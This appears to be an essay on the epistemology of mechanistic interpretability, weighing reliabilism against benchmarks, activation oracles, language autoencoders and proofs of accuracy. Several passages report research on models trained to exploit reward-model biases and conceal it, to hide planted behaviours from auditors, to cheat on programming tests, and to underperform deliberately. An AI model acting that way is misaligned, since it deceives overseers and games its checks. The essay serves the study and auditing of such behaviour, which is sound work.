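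Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in a 2025 paper on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, say that mechanistic explanations should be about the model itself, trace its causal steps from input to output, and be open to refutation by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the project can succeed only if networks contain structure that people can understand, and they adopt the existence of such structure as a working assumption.

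In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that a paragraph could explain what all of an advanced model's weights do, since the weights take up terabytes. If one could, the model would probably be far larger than it needed to be. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare studying neurons to predicting the weather from individual molecules.

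Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue, based on past results, that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and Google DeepMind reduced its work on them. Researchers also spent months finding components of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that seemed responsible for one task, but these components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

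The argument from size is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model at once. The Pizza algorithm takes only a few lines to state, because it covers one task in a small network. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a claim about a classifier's mechanism could be true of nine out of ten photographs of moles and leave out exactly those that the classifier gets wrong.

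Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying internal states through representation engineering, in which researchers identify patterns across many neurons, then amplify or suppress them to change the model's behaviour. A claim that such a pattern affects an output is a claim about a mechanism, and it requires the same kind of evidence as a claim about a circuit. Their dispute with Kästner and Crook is therefore largely about which level of description to study and how much money to spend on it.

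Williams and colleagues think that no level is uniquely correct. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, and what counts as a single step at one level may have its own mechanism at a lower one. They therefore reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They also want researchers to use behaviour more, because a component's role depends on what it contributes to the outputs. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control.

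This pluralism resolves some conflicts between explanations, but not all. One researcher may describe the melanoma classifier's neurons while another describes the larger pattern those neurons form, and both may be right. But if they assign incompatible roles to the same neurons at the same level of description, at least one of them is wrong.

### Evidence that favours one mechanism

Meeting the objection to reliabilism requires grounds that favour a model's actual mechanism over its rivals. Test accuracy could not show whether group A or some other group carries information about borders to the score, because the classifier's labels would be the same either way. A patching experiment can provide evidence on this. In an invented example, a patching effect above 0.5 has a probability of 0.9 if group A carries the information and 0.05 if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, observing such an effect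 multiplies the odds that group A carries the information by 18.

The evidence is weaker for claims about what a group of neurons computes. "Group A detects ragged borders" and "group A detects sharp edges" predict the same result for many patches. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues checked every input and still found multiple interpretations that fit equally well. In such cases, developers are justified only in claiming what all the remaining interpretations have in common, for instance that the answer depends on a certain neuron.

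All these judgements depend on the probabilities in the calculation. If patching often gave large effects for neurons that play no part in the network's ordinary processing, the figure of 0.05 would be far too low and the evidence much weaker than it looked. Researchers can estimate that figure only by measuring how often patching gives wrong results on networks whose mechanisms they already know.

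## Reliabilism applied to interpretability methods

The strength of a patching experiment depends on how reliable patching is, so a reliabilist can explain why such an experiment justifies a mechanism claim. To adapt Durán and Formanek's formula for outputs, we need only replace the model with an interpretability method. A person is then justified in believing a mechanism claim if her belief results from a method that tends to produce true mechanism claims about networks of the relevant kind.

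A biologist who sees a nucleus through a microscope can't check for it with the naked eye. Her justification comes from the reliability of the microscope and doesn't depend on how well the cell functions. Similarly, the developers' belief that group A carries information about borders would be just as well justified if the melanoma classifier were wrong about most moles.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A model's good record still supports claims about its mechanism only by ruling out mechanisms that would have performed differently, so someone with no other evidence can't tell which of the remaining mechanisms the model uses. This limits reliabilism about outputs, but a reliabilist who wants to know about mechanisms can look for a process that reliably produces true beliefs about them.

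Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* comes close to this reply by extending computational reliabilism to explanation methods. But Oh defends using explanations to learn about the world, and he leaves out generative models. Applying his idea to probes, patching and circuits to answer the six-step argument is a reconstruction.

The reply is only as good as the evidence that interpretability methods are reliable. Microscopists once needed the same kind of evidence for microscopes. In *Do We See Through a Microscope?* (1981), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes grids that technicians draw at a readable size, with a letter in each square, and then shrink until nobody can see them. The squares and letters are visible again under a good microscope, and people know what it should show because they made the grid. Researchers can test interpretability methods in a similar way by building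 networks whose mechanisms they already know and checking whether the methods find those mechanisms.

### Networks with known mechanisms

*Tracr* (2023) introduces a program that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer. The programmer knows which part of the network performs each step because she wrote the steps. If the compiled network counts the letters of a word in the second layer, a method that locates the count in the fourth layer is wrong. But the programming language can express only limited algorithms, and compiled networks are less efficient and less realistic than trained ones. According to the paper, nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

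*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise, a set of 85 "semi-synthetic" transformers whose weights were learned in training but which implement known Tracr circuits. Training makes each network match its compiled program under the kind of swap researchers use to test causal abstraction. Another network implements a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for sentences about Mary and John. This network has 24 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

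Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part of it tests methods for finding circuits. The score is based on faithfulness,

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the difference between the network's scores for two candidate answers, N is the whole network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. If the difference is 6 for the whole network, 0 for the disabled one and 4.8 for the circuit, then f = 0.8. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that a method does well only if it finds circuits that are both small and faithful.

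The other part of the benchmark tests methods for locating a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The best method trained a linear alignment map using labelled examples. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

For four of the five models, nobody knows the true circuit. A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is sufficient to reproduce the network's behaviour, but Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits in one tiny network. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how reliably a method finds a sufficient circuit. The fifth model has a planted circuit, so it is the only one where researchers can directly compare the connections a method picks out with the correct ones.

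*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved the scores. Combining several methods helped with circuits, and non-linear methods did substantially better at locating variables. The second result is hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues reached perfect scores with non-linear maps on models with random weights, so a higher score may come from the map rather than the model. Running the winning methods on random networks would help settle this.

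### Audits of planted behaviour

Researchers can't compile a large language model, but they can train one to have a secret property and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of their model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was first trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

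Four teams investigated the original model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had planted, and three of them found the hidden objective. The successful teams could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. This is weak evidence about any particular method. Even if the four teams had worked under the same conditions, three successes in four attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate. The successful teams also had access to both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

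Later work suggests that the autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder worked partly as a search engine for incriminating documents. Someone who credited the success to reading the model's internals would have misidentified the reliable process.

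Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could always chat with the model. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

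| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box tools. White-box tools, which read or change activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three or four points for models with the stronger training. In one set of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's detections of opposition to AI regulation from 1 to 8, but two of the black-box tools each raised them to 15.

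These results are not a reason to study a model's circuits by chatting with it. The agents had to identify how a model tends to behave, and models with very different mechanisms can share the same tendency. Black-box methods are well suited to finding behaviour, but other hidden properties may be harder to find this way. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

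The success rates also do not penalise false accusations, so an agent that made nine false ones and one true one would have a perfect score. All 56 models had planted behaviours, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent would accuse a model that had none. The honesty tool often produced confessions to misconduct the models had not been trained to commit, and the agents wasted time on these false leads.

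### False alarms and second methods

False alarms matter most when the feature a method is meant to detect is rare. In an invented example, the developers of the melanoma classifier screen 1,000 groups of neurons to find those that carry information about borders to the score. The method gives a positive reading for 90% of the 50 groups that do and for 10% of the 950 that don't. That makes 45 correct readings and 95 false alarms, so a positive reading is right only 32% of the time (45 out of 140).

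A second method can help. Suppose it has the same rates, and its errors are independent of the first method's errors. Among the 140 groups with positive readings, it will on average confirm 40.5 of the 45 real cases and 9.5 of the 95 false alarms. A group that both methods pick out is then a real case 81% of the time. In terms of odds,

(5/95) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.9/0.1) = 81/19.

The calculation multiplies by 9 twice because the second reading is fresh evidence. If both methods confuse ragged borders with sharp edges, it is not. Suppose that for some share of the groups the second method merely repeats the first method's reading, right or wrong, and judges the rest independently. Then the probability that two positive readings are right falls as that share grows:

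| Share of groups where the second method repeats the first | Probability that two positive readings are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 32% |

In every row, the second method on its own has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so developers can't find the problem by testing each method separately. They have to run both methods on the same networks with known mechanisms and count how often both make the same mistake.

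Hacking's discussion of microscopes suggests where to look for independence. Small dense bodies in blood platelets appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments depend on different physical processes, so it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same illusion. A probe and a sparse autoencoder that read the same layer are less independent than the two microscopes, because both rely on the same activations. Patching differs in that it changes the network, but patching along a direction that a probe found could repeat the probe's mistake.

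### Explainers that are themselves opaque

Reliabilists about interpretability methods are on familiar ground when the method is itself an opaque network. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about the activations of another copy of the same model. A user records an activation vector v from the target model and adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a marked place in the prompt:

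h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The formula scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different sources have a similar influence. The user then asks a question in English, such as "What is this person's favourite food?" The oracles learned from about a million examples. These included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions, and exercises in predicting the text before or after an activation.

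In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It did better at identifying a hidden instruction, with 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method in two of three such tests. Karvonen and colleagues also found informally that simple prompting works well for detecting a model's false statements, so an oracle may not be worth using for that.

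Karvonen and colleagues call their approach "black-box interpretability" because an oracle answers without showing how it reached the answer. A researcher who believes the answer is in the same position as a doctor who believes the melanoma classifier. The researcher cannot trace the path from activations to answer, so her justification depends on the oracle's record. A record of 21% is too poor to justify believing an answer on its own, and the oracles do not flag guesses.

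An oracle's reliability is also hard to measure, because the oracle may reconstruct the target model's input text and answer from that, as any reader could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports strong results on a common test without using the target model's internals. It also reports that descriptions of activations often reflect the describing model's knowledge of the world rather than the target model's. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by asking about invented people whose tastes the target model had learned in fine-tuning, using prompts that contained only a name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly.

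Whether a method counts as reliable can also depend on the measure used. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested an oracle on whether a model was flattering its user. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But its AUC was 0.83, meaning that its score for "Yes" was usually higher in the cases where "Yes" was right. The oracle's scores therefore contained information about flattery, but the threshold for answering "Yes" was too high.

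Bauer and colleagues also asked an oracle for the secret word ten times per case and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Answers that passed the filter were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases passed. A researcher who follows this policy is well justified in believing the few answers she accepts. An oracle with a systematic error could give the same wrong word every time, so the ten answers do not count as ten independent methods. The 94.3% figure already reflects such errors on this task, but it would not carry over to a task where they were more common.

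Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, need no labelled examples. One network describes an activation in ordinary English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't require the description to be true, and descriptions often contain invented details. For example, a description of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a king the text never mentions.

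Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence to support them. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions kept mentioning a user whose first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. Their search of the data did not rely on reading activations, so it was unlikely to share the autoencoder's errors. However, a single striking success is not enough to estimate a hit rate, let alone a false alarm rate.

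In other cases there was no ground truth to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They accept that nobody can observe this directly, so they changed conditions that should make the suspicion more or less likely. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in real evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers steered the activations away from the idea. These results are good reasons to think that the measure rises and falls with something relevant, but they do not show how often an individual description is right.

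Two later studies suggest caution about the descriptions. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructing network to choose which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It selected the activation's own description over those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a copy of that description with one claim made false, it selected the original only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points. The false claims were all about the conversation the model was reading, so anyone could check them. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's own processing.

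Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, devised tests with known answers. In one test, the autoencoder's output had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer, which the experimenters could check by removing the hint. All the scores rose early in training, but some later fell even though reconstruction kept improving. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor substitute for a record of true reports.

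### The type of method and the kind of network

The generality problem also arises here, because "the reliability of activation oracles" has no single value. The process in Bauer and colleagues' test could be "believing the oracle", with a reliability of 46.6%, or "believing the oracle when eight of ten answers agree", with a reliability of 94.3%. Results also depend on settings such as the layer examined. In the model with the Oxford documents, an autoencoder at a middle layer revealed the model's interest in reward models, but one at a later layer did not.

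Lyons's answer to the generality problem works better for interpretability methods than for human perception. He defines a type of process by its algorithm and the variables that affect how it runs. Psychologists have to infer these for the mind, but interpretability researchers have the method's code and choose the layer, the prompts and the number of samples, so they can specify the type and measure its reliability.

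They still have to say which networks the type covers. In AuditBench, the best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. For conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who knows how a model acquired its behaviour can use the appropriate figure, but one who receives an unfamiliar model usually does not know whether it has a hidden behaviour, let alone how it acquired one.

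All these records come from planted mechanisms, but researchers mostly want to know about mechanisms that arise in ordinary training, so Goldman's distinction between a track record and a propensity applies. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. But they also trained their models to hide what they had learned, which few natural behaviours would involve. It is therefore unclear whether the results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

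Researchers can narrow the gap but not close it. It is more reasonable to expect success on a natural circuit from a method that works equally well on compiled circuits, semi-synthetic circuits and behaviours planted in several ways than from one that works on only one of these. AuditBench is discouraging here, because tools that helped with the easiest models often made results worse with the hardest. A method can also predict the effects of new interventions on an ordinary network, as when replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude changed its answer from 8 to 6. A record of such predictions measures how well the method predicts the effects of interventions on natural mechanisms, but rival claims about the mechanism can sometimes predict those effects equally well.

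### Bootstrapping

Someone might try to learn that a method is reliable by using it, without relying on planted mechanisms. Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes the problem this raises for reliabilism. Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge reads. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence that it works. She sees that it reads "full", believes on that basis that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

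Each step seems to satisfy Goldman's conditions. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank come from a reliable gauge, and her beliefs about the reading come from good eyesight. Her final inference is an ordinary generalisation, which usually leads from true premises to a true conclusion. Yet she has only checked the gauge against itself. Stewart Cohen called the result "easy knowledge" in a 2002 paper, and argued that the problem affects any theory that lets a source give someone knowledge before she knows the source is reliable.

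A laboratory could make Roxanne's mistake with an activation oracle. It could ask the oracle about 1,000 activations, accept each answer as true, and record 1,000 correct answers. The mistake would be less obvious if researchers validated an autoencoder's descriptions against labels that a similar network wrote, since they would count shared errors as correct descriptions. Denamganaï assumes that the describing network's own account of an activation is true in order to test whether anyone could distinguish it from a false one. The assumption is harmless for that test, but it means the results cannot be evidence that such accounts are true.

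Roxanne's procedure is flawed because it could not have produced a bad result. She would have recorded a perfect score even for a broken gauge, so her test was not severe by Mayo's standard. Reliabilists can add a requirement that a belief in reliability must come from a procedure that would probably detect unreliability. Critics may reply that Goldman's original theory does not contain this requirement.

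Checking a method on a compiled transformer meets the requirement. The programmer knows the circuit from her own code, and a bad method would give the wrong answer. She still relies on the compiler, her memory and her eyesight, and she cannot check everything at once. But she trusts these sources for reasons unrelated to the method, just as Roxanne could have relied on a dipstick to check her gas gauge.

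Forms of reliabilism differ on whether a person needs to have done such checks. On Goldman's view, a researcher who uses a reliable method is justified even if nobody has tested it. Schmidt and Blatt would also require her to have reasons to trust the method. In practice, laboratories need those reasons whichever view is right, because they have to choose between methods.

### From reports about parts to understanding

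Even very reliable reports can combine into an unreliable account. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads. Suppose that a method describes the role of any head correctly 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. The probability that all 26 descriptions are right is

0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26.

A researcher could be justified in believing each description and still have good reason to think that the whole account contains a mistake. For the whole account to be 90% likely to be right, each description would have to be about 99.6% reliable. Researchers can instead test the account as a whole, for instance by changing several heads at once and checking whether the circuit predicts the result. Belief in the whole account then depends on the reliability of that test.

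A complete set of true reports might also leave a person without understanding. In AuditBench, one model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents auditing the model read these accurate reports about its parts but did not see what they meant, and kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

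Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar difference in their audit of the model with the Oxford documents. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected chocolate with the model's other habits. The natural language autoencoder often expressed that idea by describing a habit as a known bias of reward models. This helped agents identify the common cause, though it did not help them find significantly more habits. An auditor who accepts this explanation can search the fictitious study for biases she has not yet seen the model exploit, and predict how the model will behave.

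The ability to make such predictions is at least a large part of understanding, and here it came from an opaque source. Kvanvig could still insist that the auditor understands only because she grasps how the habits fit together, which no instrument can do for her. That seems right, but the instrument's reliability can still justify the beliefs she connects. Oracles are less promising for understanding a computation step by step. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their approach gives up the ability to examine mechanisms in detail and to accumulate knowledge of how models process information.

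### From the model to the phenomenon

Suppose that the classifier is reliable, and that a reliable method has shown how it works. It might seem to follow that researchers have learned how melanoma works. Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue against this inference in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They write f for the real process that scientists want to understand, h* for a trained model that predicts its results, and g* for an explanation of the model. The relations between them form a chain:

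f ← h* ← g*.

The arrows mean that the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the process. Comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes tests whether the model approximates the process, and comparing the explanation with the model tests whether the explanation approximates the model. Neither test uses information about the causes or mechanisms in f, so passing both cannot establish that the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin hold that this remains true even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Describing the model's circuits does not help, because it only describes the model in more detail.

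For example, anyone could read the readable pneumonia model's rule about patients with asthma, so the explanation was clearly faithful. The rule also predicted accurately for the patients in the data, but it was misleading about the disease.

In reply to reliabilists, Oh and Jin agree that a reliable model can justify believing a prediction without any account of why it is right. They object only to using the same justification for claims about causes and mechanisms in the world. This is the objection to reliabilism about outputs, applied in a new context. It does not count against the claim that a reliable method can justify beliefs about the model, since Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation describes the model correctly.

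A reliabilist can again answer by looking for a process that is reliable about causes in the world. That process could include the model and its explanation, but it would also need something else, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon. Oh and Jin think a hypothesis needs some such support even to be worth taking seriously, because a faithful explanation alone does not separate features that matter in nature from accidents of the training data. Klein and colleagues' networks drew attention to fat cells in pancreatic tissue, but the evidence linking these cells to diabetes came from measuring the tissue.

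## Whether a claim of reliability needs knowledge of internals

Step 5 of the argument against reliabilism is that someone who only wants correct diagnoses may see no reason to use interpretability methods, even though reliable ones can justify beliefs about how a model works. This objection fails if justifying a reliability claim sometimes requires knowing something about a model's internals, because then anyone who cares about reliability has a reason to study those internals.

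### From a sample to a propensity

Suppose testers draw n photographs at random from those a clinic takes, and the melanoma classifier labels all of them correctly. If its true error rate were p, the probability of a perfect score would be

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p. So 3,000 correct labels out of 3,000 are good evidence that the classifier is wrong about fewer than one photograph in a thousand. The testers can learn this without looking at a single weight.

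The calculation applies only to the kind of photograph the testers sampled. If the clinic buys a new camera or begins to see different patients, the testers need a further reason to expect the same error rate.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record cannot supply this reason. Citing the general success of deep learning does not help, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a network have failed, and even if we knew the overall rate, we could infer little from it about a particular network. A network's own score on new data is more relevant, but Duede thinks it is also insufficient. D'Amour and colleagues found that training can produce many networks with equal scores that behave differently in use.

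Real data also often have fat tails, so extreme cases are fairly common. Suppose half of all cases fall within a distance r of a distribution's centre. In a normal distribution, about one case in 1,300 lies more than 5r from the centre. In a Cauchy distribution, one of Duede's examples of a fat-tailed distribution, about one in eight does. Extreme cases can differ from each other in so many ways that even a large test set may omit the ones that matter.

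Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but not in the way they are justified in relying on a thermometer, which exploits a law-like physical process, or on a simulation, which follows a procedure informed by theory. He also rejects the comparison with trusting a human expert, and concludes that philosophers need a new account of this justification.

His argument shows that a score on one held-out set is not enough, but testers may not need knowledge of internals to fill the gap. They can collect photographs from other hospitals and seek out unusual moles. D'Amour and colleagues discovered how their networks differed by testing them on new kinds of image, without explaining the weights. But testers can't try everything, so they need reasons to try some things before others, and knowledge of internals can supply such reasons. Someone who knows that her thermometer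 contains mercury has a reason to test it near −39 °C, where mercury freezes. She would not have had that reason from readings in mild weather, however many she took.

### Endogenous features

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises a similar problem for Durán's theory. Most of Durán's reliability indicators concern things outside the algorithm, but Alvarado argues that an artefact's own (endogenous) features are indispensable to its reliability.

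Reliability depends on internal features, but it doesn't follow that people must know those features to know that something is reliable. A thermometer is accurate because of its liquid and its tube, just as the classifier is accurate because of its weights. But the thermometer's owner can find out that it is accurate by comparing it with the weather report.

Another of Alvarado's challenges, about opacity of errors, may fill this gap. Schmidt and Blatt cite him to support giving certifiers some information about a system's inner workings. A certifier who knows only that a program is wrong one time in a thousand cannot tell whether its errors are scattered among all patients or concentrated in one group. But Schmidt and Blatt also recommend tests resembling clinical trials, and they warn that collecting information about a system's internals may mean collecting less external evidence. Testing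 each group of patients separately would show where the errors fall, if someone has thought of the right groups.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) gives an example, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues, in which a hospital trains a network to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The x-rays of patients with Covid come from one collection and those of patients without it from another. The network learns partly to tell the collections apart, using features such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. It does very well on test images from the same two collections.

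Vandenburgh argues that even if such a network were usually right, its users would not know that its outputs were correct. He compares them to a court that blames a bus company for a crash because the company runs 80% of the city's buses. Courts that reasoned this way would be right most of the time, but the percentage has no direct connection with the crash. Vandenburgh thinks knowledge requires safety, which means that the belief is true in every nearby possible situation in which the person holds it. If the patient could easily have stood differently and received the same diagnosis without having Covid, a belief in that diagnosis is unsafe.

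Durán's theory is about justification, so he could accept that some justified beliefs are not safe enough to be knowledge. The safety condition separates models that depend on the right features from models that are right for irrelevant reasons. It does not rule out knowledge from machine learning altogether. Grindrod, in *Computational Beliefs*, argues that beliefs based on an algorithm's outputs can be reliable, safe and sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.

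Testers can check for much of this by experimenting on inputs. If cropping out the space above the shoulders changes the diagnosis, the belief was unsafe, and testers can learn this without finding the neurons responsible. But they might never think to crop the x-rays. In Vandenburgh's example, a tool for interpreting the network shows that it focuses on irrelevant parts of the image. He adds that it is usually unclear how the features such tools highlight affect the decision, so the tool can suggest an experiment, but testers usually still need to run it.

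The pneumonia data that Rich Caruana and colleagues discuss are a harder case, because even a perfect score on held-out records would have been misleading. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2% of patients with asthma died after going straight to intensive care, but 20% would have died at home. A model that gives these patients a 2% risk will be right about new ones as long as hospitals keep sending them to intensive care. If doctors send them home because of the prediction, they change the conditions under which the model was reliable, and its estimate becomes too low by a factor of ten.

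The researchers could have found the problem without their readable model by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some patients' records and checking whether the opaque network's predicted risk fell, but they would have had to think of asthma first. They also needed to know that patients with asthma received intensive care, which they could not have learned by examining either model.

### The range of inputs

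A network can be reliable on the inputs it usually receives but unreliable on most of those it could receive. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, cites an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, who showed a vision model vehicles in various poses. The model recognised them in typical poses but misclassified 97% of possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute.

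Buijsman thinks people are sometimes justified in believing a network's output. Hardly anyone could be if justification required the process to be reliable over all possible inputs, so he proposes measuring reliability over a smaller range. The range depends on the content of the belief and on which inputs are similar to the actual one. He doubts that a narrower description of the process could replace this restriction, because a user who believes whatever the system reports has the same kind of evidence every time.

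Suppose the melanoma classifier is right about 855 of 900 photographs of white skin and 45 of 100 photographs of darker skin. It is 90% accurate overall, but the relevant figure for a patient with darker skin is 45%. The relevant figure also depends on the content of the belief. In the clinic example, the classifier was right 90% of the time, but only 8% of its "melanoma" outputs were correct.

It is hard to say which inputs are similar. A scooter on two wheels and the same scooter doing a wheelie look similar to a person, but the vision model classified them in unrelated categories. A judgment of similarity must therefore account for the features that affect the model's output. Knowing the mechanism would help researchers identify these features, although Alcorn and colleagues learned a great deal just by rotating vehicles.

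The range can also change with time. When the pandemic began, people suddenly started buying garden equipment, which fraud-detection programs had until then rightly treated as suspicious. A bank that knew which purchases its program treated as suspicious could have predicted the false alarms as soon as its customers' habits changed, though it could not have predicted the pandemic itself from the program's internals.

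### Errors too rare to affect the score

Humphreys objects that reliabilists count errors without considering how bad they are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates the objection with a program that identifies suspects by their faces. The program has an excellent record, but then it misidentifies one person. Its success rate hardly changes, yet Humphreys thinks such a serious error can be reason enough to stop judging the program reliable.

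Testing is a poor way to find such errors. To be confident that they occur less than once in 100,000 cases, testers would need to run about 300,000 cases without finding one. A single error does not always mean that the program is worse than people thought, since even a program that errs once in a million cases will eventually make a mistake. It is more important to know whether the cause will produce more errors, and finding out may require investigating the program.

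Durán finds the objection compelling enough to need a reply. He attributes serious errors to reliability indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing, and proposes conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their assessment of an algorithm. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software failed because a number representing horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit format could hold. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

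According to Durán, formal verification, a mathematical check of whether a program meets a specification, would have found the fault. This is a good defence of reliabilism, but it also partly supports Alvarado, because formal verification examines the program's code. A test with Ariane 5's expected velocities would also have revealed the fault, but no one ran one. Engineers can find a 16-bit limit by reading ordinary code, but they usually can't find where a neural network fails by reading its weights.

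### Proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how accurate networks are by using an understanding of how they work. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so they could also run each network on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

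The networks all worked in much the same way. Each gave more attention to larger numbers and copied the number that received the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, so a 12 received nearly 12 times as much attention as a 10.

Gross and colleagues used this account to write programs that calculate a lower bound b from a network's weights, with a proof that

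true accuracy ≥ b.

A null proof establishes only that accuracy is at least 0, while running every input gives the exact accuracy at great cost. Between these extremes, they compared strategies that used different amounts of their account. The bounds here are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
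| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for tightening sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

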